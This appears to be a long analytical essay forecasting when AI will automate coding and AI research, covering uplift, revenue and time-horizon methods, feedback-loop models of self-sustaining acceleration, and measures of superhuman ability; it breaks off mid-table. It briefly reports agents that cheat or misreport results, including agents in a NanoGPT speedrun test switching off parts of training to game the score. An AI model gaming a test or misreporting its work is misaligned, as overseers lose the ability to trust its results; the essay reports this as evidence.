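The uplift method assumes that the gain from AI grows exponentially. The gain is uplift minus 1, because uplift is 1x with no help from AI. In August, Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2x and the threshold at 20x. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, until about May 2028.

The next table changes one of his values at a time.

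| Value changed | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The threshold affects the forecast least. Raising it from 20x to 32x delays the forecast date by only four months, while the date varies by 20 months across the disputed range for present uplift. METR's trial with newer tools and Anthropic's employee survey gave the two alternative starting values for that uplift. Measuring how much AI helps programmers now would therefore improve the forecast more than refining the 20x threshold.

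The doubling time also relies on self-reports. Heavy users at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in a survey seven months later, employees' answers averaged 4x with Mythos Preview. The gain above 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly to defer to researchers who thought growth was slower.

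The group argues that exaggeration by employees affects the doubling time only if it is growing. That is correct if they always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion. If the true gain were half the reported one in both surveys, it would have risen from 0.125 to 1.5, which is the same number of doublings. But the two surveys asked different groups of people and averaged their answers differently. If true uplift had risen from 1.25x to only 1.7x in those seven months, the doubling time would be 4.7 months.

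A reader of the August update objected to the threshold itself. If programmers become 20 times as fast but AI produces nothing without them, a company that fired them would have no software. A 20x uplift doesn't rule this out. A company with that uplift would keep a twentieth of its output if it gave up its AI, so it would rather lose its programmers only if AI working alone could produce more than that. This is a low bar for an AI that already does nearly all the work. If the human share of the work can't shrink, Amdahl's law implies that people do less than 5% of it. But that share may include deciding what to build or noticing that the program solves the wrong problem, and then the rest of the work is worth little without it.

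Brendan Halstead, one of the update's authors, thinks the trustworthiness of AI could also become a bottleneck. An agent that cheats or misreports its results needs someone to check its work. If honesty improves more slowly than technical skill, uplift could grow more slowly even while agents keep getting better at programming.

### Revenue

For the third method, the group fits a curve relating the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The group then guesses what the leading company's annualised revenue would be when it first had an automated coder, and uses the curve to find the corresponding ECI score.

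Basing the revenue forecast on the ECI instead of the calendar lets it adjust if scarce chips slow progress or AI research speeds it up. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expected that to slow soon and assumed current growth of five- to sevenfold a year.

Revenue figures are more objective than employees' estimates of their own speed. However, a company can earn more without improving its AI, by giving customers a larger share of its chips or by raising its margins. It could also keep its best coding system for its own researchers, and then its revenue would lag behind its AI's ability.

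Nobody has seen a company with an automated coder, so no evidence supports the threshold. At sixfold growth a year, a threshold ten times as high would delay the forecast by 15 months. The method is a useful check on whether progress is slowing, but it can't predict when an automated coder will arrive to within a year.

### Do three matching forecasts count as three?

The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date in August, which surprised him and made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the parameters without working out the results. The group admits that its members might still have chosen values that confirmed their existing views, and that Eli Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before setting his uplift parameters.

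The agreement is less impressive because the methods are not independent. In the group's full model, each method only sets the level of capability at which the automated coder arrives. The same projection of compute and research progress then determines when AI reaches that level, so if the projection is a year too slow, all three dates come out late. The levels also came from one person, who had thought about the subject for years and already expected the automated coder soon.

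The plain calculations agree less well. With a constant doubling time, the time-horizon method gives a date a year later than the uplift method. The two dates match if each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

The agreement is some evidence for the thresholds, because a horizon of one working year, an uplift of 20x and a certain level of revenue could have implied very different levels of capability. In that case, at least one threshold would have been badly wrong. But even perfect agreement can't show that progress will continue at the assumed pace.

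METR's report on Anthropic exposed that weakness within three months. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

Greenblatt's formula implies that labour must be about 4.9 times as productive to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold, if software accounts for half of all progress. Restarting the uplift method in November 2026 with 5x instead of 2x moves its estimate from May 2028 to October 2027. This calculation is rough because it treats research labour and coding as the same thing and attributes the whole speed-up to AI-assisted labour. If extra computing power for experiments also contributed, as Tadepalli argues, the date would be later.

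### From coding to choosing experiments

An automated coder would build and run whatever experiments its users chose. A superhuman AI researcher would also need the research taste to choose them well. Better taste saves computing power as well as time. If it raised the share of experiments that succeed from one in ten to two in ten, a researcher would make twice the progress with the same chips.

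Lifland recently estimated that a top researcher's taste is 4 times as good as the median researcher's, up from his earlier estimate of 3.7 times. The model assumes that the value of taste grows exponentially as ability rises above the median. If a top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, then under the earlier estimate an AI nine standard deviations above it would have taste 3.7³, or about 50, times as valuable as the median researcher's. There has never been a researcher that good, so nobody knows whether ideas that much better exist.

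There is some direct evidence about current models' research taste. Halstead reports that, in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of research taste. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which AI was sometimes better than people at predicting which research ideas would succeed, and Anthropic's finding that its models are sometimes better at judging which next step is worth taking.

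Like most benchmarks, these tests favour questions with quick answers, because scoring a prediction about an experiment requires someone to know the result already or be able to find it out easily. They leave out the choice of what to study for the next year. AI did badly when it had to come up with something worthwhile itself, both in designing evaluations for METR and in writing the two papers that researchers rejected. Choosing well between given options is part of research taste, but thinking of good options is probably harder.

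In their November update, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated research taste linearly at the recent pace of progress. This gives a superhuman AI researcher in July 2027, or September if they allow for uncertainty about the parameters. When they kept only the runs of their full model that reproduced a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, half reached this milestone by February 2027.

In the typical run that passed this filter, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, although nobody measured that. So large a speed-up usually requires good taste in the model, so selecting for the speed-up also selects for good taste. If something else caused part of the speed-up, such as more experiments or an unusually good training run, the filter overestimates present taste and makes the forecast too early. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI rarely made fully autonomous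 contributions, which is hard to reconcile with having thousands of copies of a median researcher.

Lifland and colleagues also extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation, and get late 2027. We can check this roughly using the share that Claude leads, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through these two values reaches 100% around November 2027. An S-curve through them that rises fastest at 50% reaches 99% around April 2027. Both calculations assume that the share can reach 100%, but the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over. People also still supervise the work Claude leads, so even a share of 100% would not mean research without people.

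A fourth calculation extrapolates the productivity gains that employees report and gives mid-2028. The estimates range from early 2027 to mid-2028, but the uncertainty is wider than that because all the methods rely heavily on recent data from Anthropic. Everyone who wrote the update considers a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

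### What agents achieve on their own

Extrapolations of uplift describe people and AI working together, so forecasts of research without people also need tests in which agents work alone. METR designed one, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, that compares how much improvement people and agents achieve for the same spending. Agents are usually better value for small, easy improvements, but their progress tends to stall as the budget grows. The budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement is called the agent's expenditure horizon.

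METR applied this to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. Two of the most active contributors and an AI model estimated the work behind these gains. Both the human and AI estimates came to about 16 hours per 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

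Each agent started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Spending that much on human work would produce a gain of about 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human work on the whole contest.

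The cost of the human work is very uncertain. If every 1% improvement had cost $2,500, a 33-fold speed-up would have cost nearly $900,000, more than three times METR's estimate of the total. The two figures are consistent only if early improvements cost much less than late ones. That is plausible, since people find the easy ideas first, and it would mean the agents faced a harder version of the problem than most of the volunteers had.

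The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project. He admired one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5, but most of the other ideas only adjusted existing settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. The contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so an agent that mostly adjusts settings skips much of the work that leads to larger advances.

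None of the tested models was newer than Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1.5% for its predecessor. If the newer models' expenditure horizons have risen to tens of thousands of dollars, that would be strong evidence that agents can keep making progress without help. The test is cheap enough to repeat with each new model, and a series of results would be a better basis for a forecast than employees' estimates of their own productivity. However, the test covers only a problem with a precise goal and a quick, reliable score.

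AI has had more success in other tests. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems autonomously found better solutions than people to one problem in AI safety research. In another project, an automated system generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. But GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

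These results are consistent if agents can already do short research tasks well when the goal is clear. Agents rarely keep producing original ideas over a long project. A few successes also can't show how often agents would succeed on the full range of problems a company's researchers face.

### Months-long projects by mid-2028

Chan and colleagues write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. According to a note in their paper, the date extends the trend since 2024 in METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every three months. They don't mention research taste in the forecast. The paper has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

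The paper does not show its calculation, so the table below repeats it. The 50% horizons start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, and the 80% horizons from 3.1 hours in April. A working month is 167 hours.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon in mid-2028 | 80% horizon in mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46 working months | 7.5 working months |
| 4 months | 9 working months | 1.7 working months |
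| 7 months | 1.1 working months | 1 working week |

The forecast is cautious for a 50% success rate, because agents would reach projects that take several months by the forecast date even if the doubling time rose from three months to four. Reaching such projects at an 80% success rate would require the three-month doubling time to continue for more than two years. At the older rate, agents would still be far from that goal.

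METR's tasks are also less messy than most research. If the 18-fold gap between test results and real work persists for OpenAI's agents, the 9 working months in the table shrink to about two working weeks. Even at the fastest rate, 46 months would shrink to less than three. The forecast therefore depends on the fast trend continuing, a lenient success rate, or the gap narrowing.

Chan and colleagues have good reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work. This research is mostly digital, much of it has clear measures of success, and the companies have plenty of data about how they do it. The argument applies best to tasks such as making training faster. It is weaker for deciding which research direction should get the next six months of a company's computing power, because success there can't be measured quickly.

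The evidence partly supports the forecast that AI will do nearly all the coding at leading AI companies by the end of 2028. The time-horizon record is long enough for a forecast of about two years, and recent models have outpaced the old trend, but the threshold is still a matter of judgement. The evidence for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, or any other particular year, is weak. No established data series measures research taste, most of the recent data come from one company, and the tests of agents working alone cover few problems and mostly older models.

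## Testing whether AI research by AI would sustain its own acceleration

A company whose AI could replace its human researchers would speed up its research at first, because it could run far more copies of that AI than it ever had employees. Progress might not keep accelerating, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Each further improvement takes more work, so a growing AI workforce may only keep progress at a steady pace.

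Many technologies contribute to their own development without causing runaway acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that better computer chips make better chip-design tools possible. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate.

### When each doubling comes faster than the last

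The simplest test uses a single number, $r$, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. The next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes

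$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long.

If $r$ is 1.2, the work grows 1.78-fold while the workforce grows 2-fold, so each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next two take 5.3 and 4.8 months, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into 55 months. If $r$ is 0.7, the work grows 2.69-fold, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, and progress slows.

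| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to 32-fold efficiency | Time to 1,000-fold efficiency | Infinite on paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 59 months | 27 years | never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 30 months | 5 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 21 months | 29 months | 33 months |

These times hold only if twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If researchers duplicate each other's work, and doubling their number raises output only 1.4-fold, an $r$ of 1.2 still produces acceleration, but the time rises from 55 months to 107.

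Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite, and a curve that reaches infinity on a certain date can fit well for a long time and still stop applying before then. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes how Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two millennia of world population in 1960 and dated the point of infinite growth to 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade.

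The early part of the curve is also hard to recognise. With an $r$ of 1.2, the second doubling would take only three weeks less than the first. Published estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 1.6-fold to 20-fold, so outsiders could not detect such a small change. A company could be well into self-sustaining acceleration before its efficiency data showed it.

### Estimating r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this test in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. They compared past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Some of the best data came from image recognition, where $r$ was about 1.4. Eth and Davidson considered a value above 1 quite plausible for AI research in general.

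*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) gives new estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates were all above 1, but they were very uncertain, and their ranges, taken together, included values above and below 1. Like earlier work, the paper measured research effort by the number of published papers. This measure leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. The transformer, for example, uses a type of connection between layers inspired by image recognition research. It is also unclear which outside papers to include, since most contributed nothing to language models.

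Their second method used OpenAI's own inputs after the release of ChatGPT. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, and compute made up about two thirds of the cost of research. Efficiency grew about 3-fold. In natural logarithms, this gives

$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

which is so close to 1 that small errors in the inputs would change the answer.

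However, this calculation describes a period when staff and compute both grew. In an explosion driven only by software, AI would multiply the labour while the supply of chips for experiments stayed fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour accounts for a third of research effort, every estimate of $r$ falls by a factor of three, which puts them all below 1. OpenAI's $r$ would still exceed 1 only if efficiency had grown more than 30-fold a year. Only the estimates of catch-up progress reach such rates, and they don't measure how fast the leading company advances.

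A more basic problem is that $r$ treats improving AI as equivalent to running more of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks, and only gains in the second are like adding researchers.

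Ho and Whitfill similarly point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would hardly advance AI research. Correcting for this could raise the estimate of $r$, because an AI that becomes smarter as well as cheaper may contribute more than the number of copies would imply. It could also lower the estimate, because intelligence may have grown more slowly than efficiency.

### Following a gain around the loop

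Cunningham and colleagues replace $r$ with a condition that uses the capability of the models directly. Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. Models become more capable, the more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort leads to further gains in efficiency. If these come to more than 1%, the next round is larger still. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires that

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{response of effort to capability} \times \text{response of capability to efficiency} > 1$$

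The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which makes it 1. They count one unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency as 6.5 ECI points, the same as for compute. The remaining factor is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate the value at which the condition is met:

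$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon > 0.15$$

Each ECI point would therefore have to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 came out in early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's employees reported in March 2026, each point added about 9% to productivity (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, and it would have reached 1 if productivity had risen almost 12-fold instead of fourfold.

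Anthropic's employees did report a 12-fold gain in October, but for a newer internal model. That model was probably more than 16 points above Claude Sonnet 3.7, so 16 points would account for less than a 12-fold gain. Even so, these informal polls suggest that each additional point helps more than earlier ones did, as Cunningham and colleagues expect. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 helped researchers much more than replacing GPT-1 with GPT-2 did. An average over the last 16 points may understate the effect of the next point.

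### How far the inputs could move the answer

In its note on the paper, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The threefold growth in efficiency comes from text-prediction data that end in 2023. In the table, other published estimates replace this figure, and everything else is unchanged.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Effort each ECI point must add | Product if productivity rose fourfold |
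|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 0.43 | 36% | 0.24 |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 6x | 1.6 | 9% | 0.92 |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

Ho considers a tenfold gain most likely for all of training. Combined with the same employee survey, that estimate implies that acceleration is already self-sustaining. The conclusion that it isn't therefore depends on which estimate is used, and the estimates differ widely.

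Two other inputs have the opposite effect. Research effort may be growing more than threefold a year now that companies run many coding agents, which would lower the return to research. The fourfold figure is also employees' own estimate of how much faster they worked, and total research effort would rise by less.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate how effort responds to capability. Older data imply that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. The value of more copies depends on how large a part they play in research, which for a company that spends efficiently equals their share of the research budget. If a point is worth 30% more copies, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. If it is worth only 15% more, even the whole budget would fall just short. Companies do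 not publish this share, so a single disclosed figure could improve the estimate considerably.

Another rough check comes from METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. If software accounts for half of all progress, software research must have become 2.8 times as fast. Spread over 16 ECI points, that is a little under 7% per point. If doubling research effort raises output only 1.4-fold because researchers duplicate work, effort must have grown almost eightfold, or 14% per point. Both values are below the threshold, the second only barely.

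The finding makes it hard to argue that the feedback is negligible, but it can't show that the acceleration would sustain itself, because Anthropic was still adding staff and increasing its spending on compute about fourfold a year. If the feedback is below the threshold for sustaining acceleration, progress would slow again once those inputs stopped growing, even if it had reached twice its old pace. A company is unlikely to stop buying chips just to test this, but it could publish how much each new model adds to research effort after accounting for growth in the other inputs.

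### Inputs that could hold the loop back

Even if the product exceeded 1, it might later fall to 1 or below, because as one input becomes plentiful, research can depend more on another that remains scarce.

The most immediate concern is whether there will be enough chips for experiments. In 2024, about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the rest went to experiments. If researchers can't make progress without running more experiments, extra AI labour eventually adds nothing, however high $r$ is.

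In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research. They examined how AI companies divided their spending between staff and compute as relative prices changed, since a company that readily switches to the cheaper input can probably replace one with the other. Their results depend on how they model experiments. Labour can largely replace compute if small experiments remain useful as models grow, but not if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call the findings inconclusive.

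Researchers can work around a shortage of chips by using better software to run the same experiment with less compute, and better judgement to skip experiments that would have failed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding, because the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing the improvements they find, which would test the effect of compute shortages more directly than data on past spending does.

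Training compute could also become a limit, since some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $T$ training compute. If both $A$ and $T$ start at 1, algorithms ten times as good add nothing by themselves. With ten times the compute as well, capability rises a hundredfold. In such a world, automated researchers would soon run out of useful work on a fixed stock of chips.

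But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected more compute each year. If their compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because the leading companies have had little need to search for them.

Better training data may account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Developers can filter a collection of text only so well, so filtering looks like a one-time gain. But AI could design more practice environments for reinforcement learning, which would improve the next model. This works best on tasks where a program can check the result.

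Human judgement would limit the loop if AI could carry out research but not choose its direction. Running more agents would bring less and less benefit, because the people choosing among their results could not keep up. Better research taste in AI would remove this limit, so it should weaken as models improve. Until then, a forecast for research as a whole could be far too high if it is based on the measured return on coding agents.

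AI may also improve only some of the methods used to train a model. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls to 55% of the original, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the gain would be only 2-fold. Some methods are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

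This would make progress speed up, perhaps dramatically, and then slow when the easy part is finished. METR's NanoGPT test, in which agents found easy improvements quickly and then stalled, fits that pattern. The acceleration could continue if AI learned to improve the second process as well. A forecaster who observes a brief acceleration should therefore find out which methods improved and how much further they can improve.

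### Faster algorithms without more useful AI

The feedback loop needs only an AI that is good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this narrow capability from the broad capabilities that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capability can feed back into research and accelerate even if progress in broad capabilities does not speed up.

Suppose, for example, that $r$ is 1.2, so each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the last. Suppose also that each doubling improves AI's work in hospitals and law firms by only 80% as much as the previous one, because the necessary experience is hard to collect. Progress in algorithms then accelerates, while AI's work in hospitals and law firms improves more and more slowly. The total gain there never exceeds five times the gain from the first doubling, however many follow.

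Broad capability accelerates only if its gain per doubling shrinks more slowly than the doublings speed up, which in this example means by less than 11% each time. There is no good evidence on the actual rate. Cunningham and colleagues think ECI scores have responded to compute at a roughly constant rate, but the index favours work that computers can check. METR's finding at Anthropic also concerns well-specified tasks, so neither result rules out an acceleration limited to narrow tasks.

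Such an acceleration could still have large effects. For example, Cunningham and colleagues describe AI solving long-standing problems in mathematics and discovering new materials while messier fields advance slowly. The acceleration could also broaden suddenly if an AI that only optimised benchmark scores discovered a way for models to keep learning while they work. The narrow model is therefore a reason to expect a longer and more uncertain gap between automated AI research and AGI, but not to be confident that the gap will remain.

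### Buying more chips with the proceeds

The calculations so far have held the supply of compute fixed. But more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. Davidson and colleagues combine this economic loop with the technological one. In their model, research in one sector also makes other sectors more productive. For example, better software can help people design better hardware. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

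In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. The simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, which nobody has achieved, so the six years don't start from today. The main lesson is that the software loop doesn't have to exceed the threshold by itself.

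A rough calculation with the numbers above shows how much the economic loop could add. The revenue of the leading AI company has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or about 0.15 per point in natural logarithms. If compute rises in proportion to revenue, and one unit of the logarithm of compute is worth 6.5 points, the strength of the loop through training compute is

$$0.15 \times 6.5 \approx 1$$

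This would put a single company at the threshold even without any contribution from AI research, and adding the 0.56 from the software loop would take it well past that threshold.

For the industry as a whole, this calculation is much too optimistic. Companies can take chips from each other, but together they can't buy more than the factories make. Revenue also rises because customers adopt existing models, so better models caused only part of the increase.

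The effect on the wider economy is far smaller. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If the ECI rises 42 points in that time, each point adds about 0.02% to output, and the same loop has a strength of roughly 0.001. The economic loop is strong for a growing company with access to chips but, for now, almost absent from the world economy. It is also the slowest of the loops, because factories and power stations take years to build.

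### Growth to infinity needs ever shorter cycles

Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that models of this kind make infinite growth look too easy. They treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, someone has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls this delay the "generation time".

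If every generation takes at least a month, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be very fast and keep speeding up, but it can't become infinite by a particular date. For that to happen, generation times would have to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Halving the time with each generation is quick enough, because 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their sum grows without limit.

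In the case with an $r$ of 1.2, suppose each generation doubles efficiency but takes at least three months. The time per doubling falls from six months to three after six doublings, which take a little over two years. Efficiency then keeps doubling every three months, or rising 16-fold a year, so it doesn't become infinite in month 55 as it would without the minimum. If later generations each brought more than one doubling, efficiency would grow faster but still never become infinite.

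Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI good at research and would soon stop improving by itself. Better methods of training on text take months, and new machines for printing chips can take decades. He expects growth to speed up while AI replaces slow human steps, then settle into fast exponential growth. That could still be dangerous, since a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

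His argument also makes it harder to settle the question with measurements. An elasticity above 1 today is some evidence that acceleration will continue, but whether growth becomes infinite depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has reached. Rising growth rates don't show that it will either. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite.

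A projection can also reach infinity because of the measure it uses. METR's time horizon would be infinite for an agent that never failed at METR's kinds of tasks, even if that agent could not learn on the job or do creative work. On the accelerating curve used to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, the horizon becomes infinite in August 2029. That would mean perfect reliability on those tasks, which is impressive but is not unlimited intelligence.

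The evidence partly supports the claim that automating AI research would speed up progress for a time, since AI assistance already seems to have done so at Anthropic. The evidence that the acceleration would then sustain itself is weak. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is unusually clear because it follows from the definition, but nobody has measured the strength of the feedback loop over time or tested an earlier forecast of it. The evidence is also weak for the opposite claim, that scarce chips or harder ideas would stop the acceleration, because reasonable choices of the inputs can put the loop above or below the threshold.

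## From AGI to superintelligence

METR times human workers on its tasks, people write the questions behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the AI Futures Project rates AI's research taste on a scale based on human researchers. These measures can show AI catching up with people, but not how far its general ability exceeds that of the best humans, because a model that solves every task has reached the end of the scale.

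No measured trend covers the step from AGI to superintelligence, so forecasters have to use indirect evidence, such as the few fields in which AI already outperforms every human, the falling cost of AI work, and models of how far automated research could go.

### Measuring ability above the human level

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in a way that cannot be tested directly, because a test would require comparing an AI with tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years. They suggest substitutes, including contests between AI systems, computer-generated problems of increasing complexity, and indirect signs such as economic productivity.

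They also refer to a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which has no human ceiling:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI system, $\mu$ stands for each task that a computer could in principle simulate, and $V$ is the system's expected reward on that task. $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count most. The score gives "more intelligent than any human" an exact meaning, but no computer can calculate it, so nobody can plot its trend.

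Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. But the threshold for superintelligence depends on the scale used. Suppose the median chess professional is rated 2,500 and the best human 2,850. The AI Futures Project requires superintelligence to beat the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional, which gives a rating of 3,550. As Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. On that measure, the best human is 7.5 times as strong as the median professional, and superintelligence would have to be 20.5 times as strong, which is a rating of only about 3,025. The definition gives these different thresholds even in chess, where results are exact, so it is much less precise for cognitive work in general.

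### How far AI has gone beyond people

In Go, AI quickly went far beyond the human level. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. The following year, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind gave it an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. That difference implies odds of about 4,000 to one in AlphaGo Zero's favor, and it won all 100 games of a match against the earlier version.

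Go programs kept improving past the human level because their training no longer depended on people. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Superhuman programs can still have surprising weaknesses. Researchers trained a program to search for them in KataGo, a leading Go program, and in 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, used the strategy it found to win 14 of 15 games.

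Research mathematics is a more recent example. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-constructed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a proposed proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. They also mention hundreds of manuscripts that an OpenAI model produced in a single batch. Many of the proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results not checked this way could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

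These results don't show how far AI is ahead of mathematicians. Mathematics has no equivalent of an Elo rating, and an open problem may have remained unsolved after decades of work by the best specialists or after only a few weeks of work by two people. The number of problems solved is also a poor measure, because AI can attempt far more problems than people have time for.

Both fields have a clear criterion for success, and in both AI works within rules and concepts that people supplied. Genewein and colleagues call this exploratory creativity, a term from the philosopher Margaret Boden, and distinguish it from creating an entirely new way of thinking. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed testing for the second kind by asking whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025, he thought the answer was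 clearly no.

AI's success at Go is good evidence that AI can surpass people where it can generate its own practice and score it reliably, but weak evidence that it can do so in management or medicine, where neither is easy. A general superintelligence would have to surpass people in those fields too, so more narrow successes would strengthen the case for it only if they began to include such fields.

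### Four routes and the trends behind them

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all be taken at once.

| Route | Closest measured trend | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
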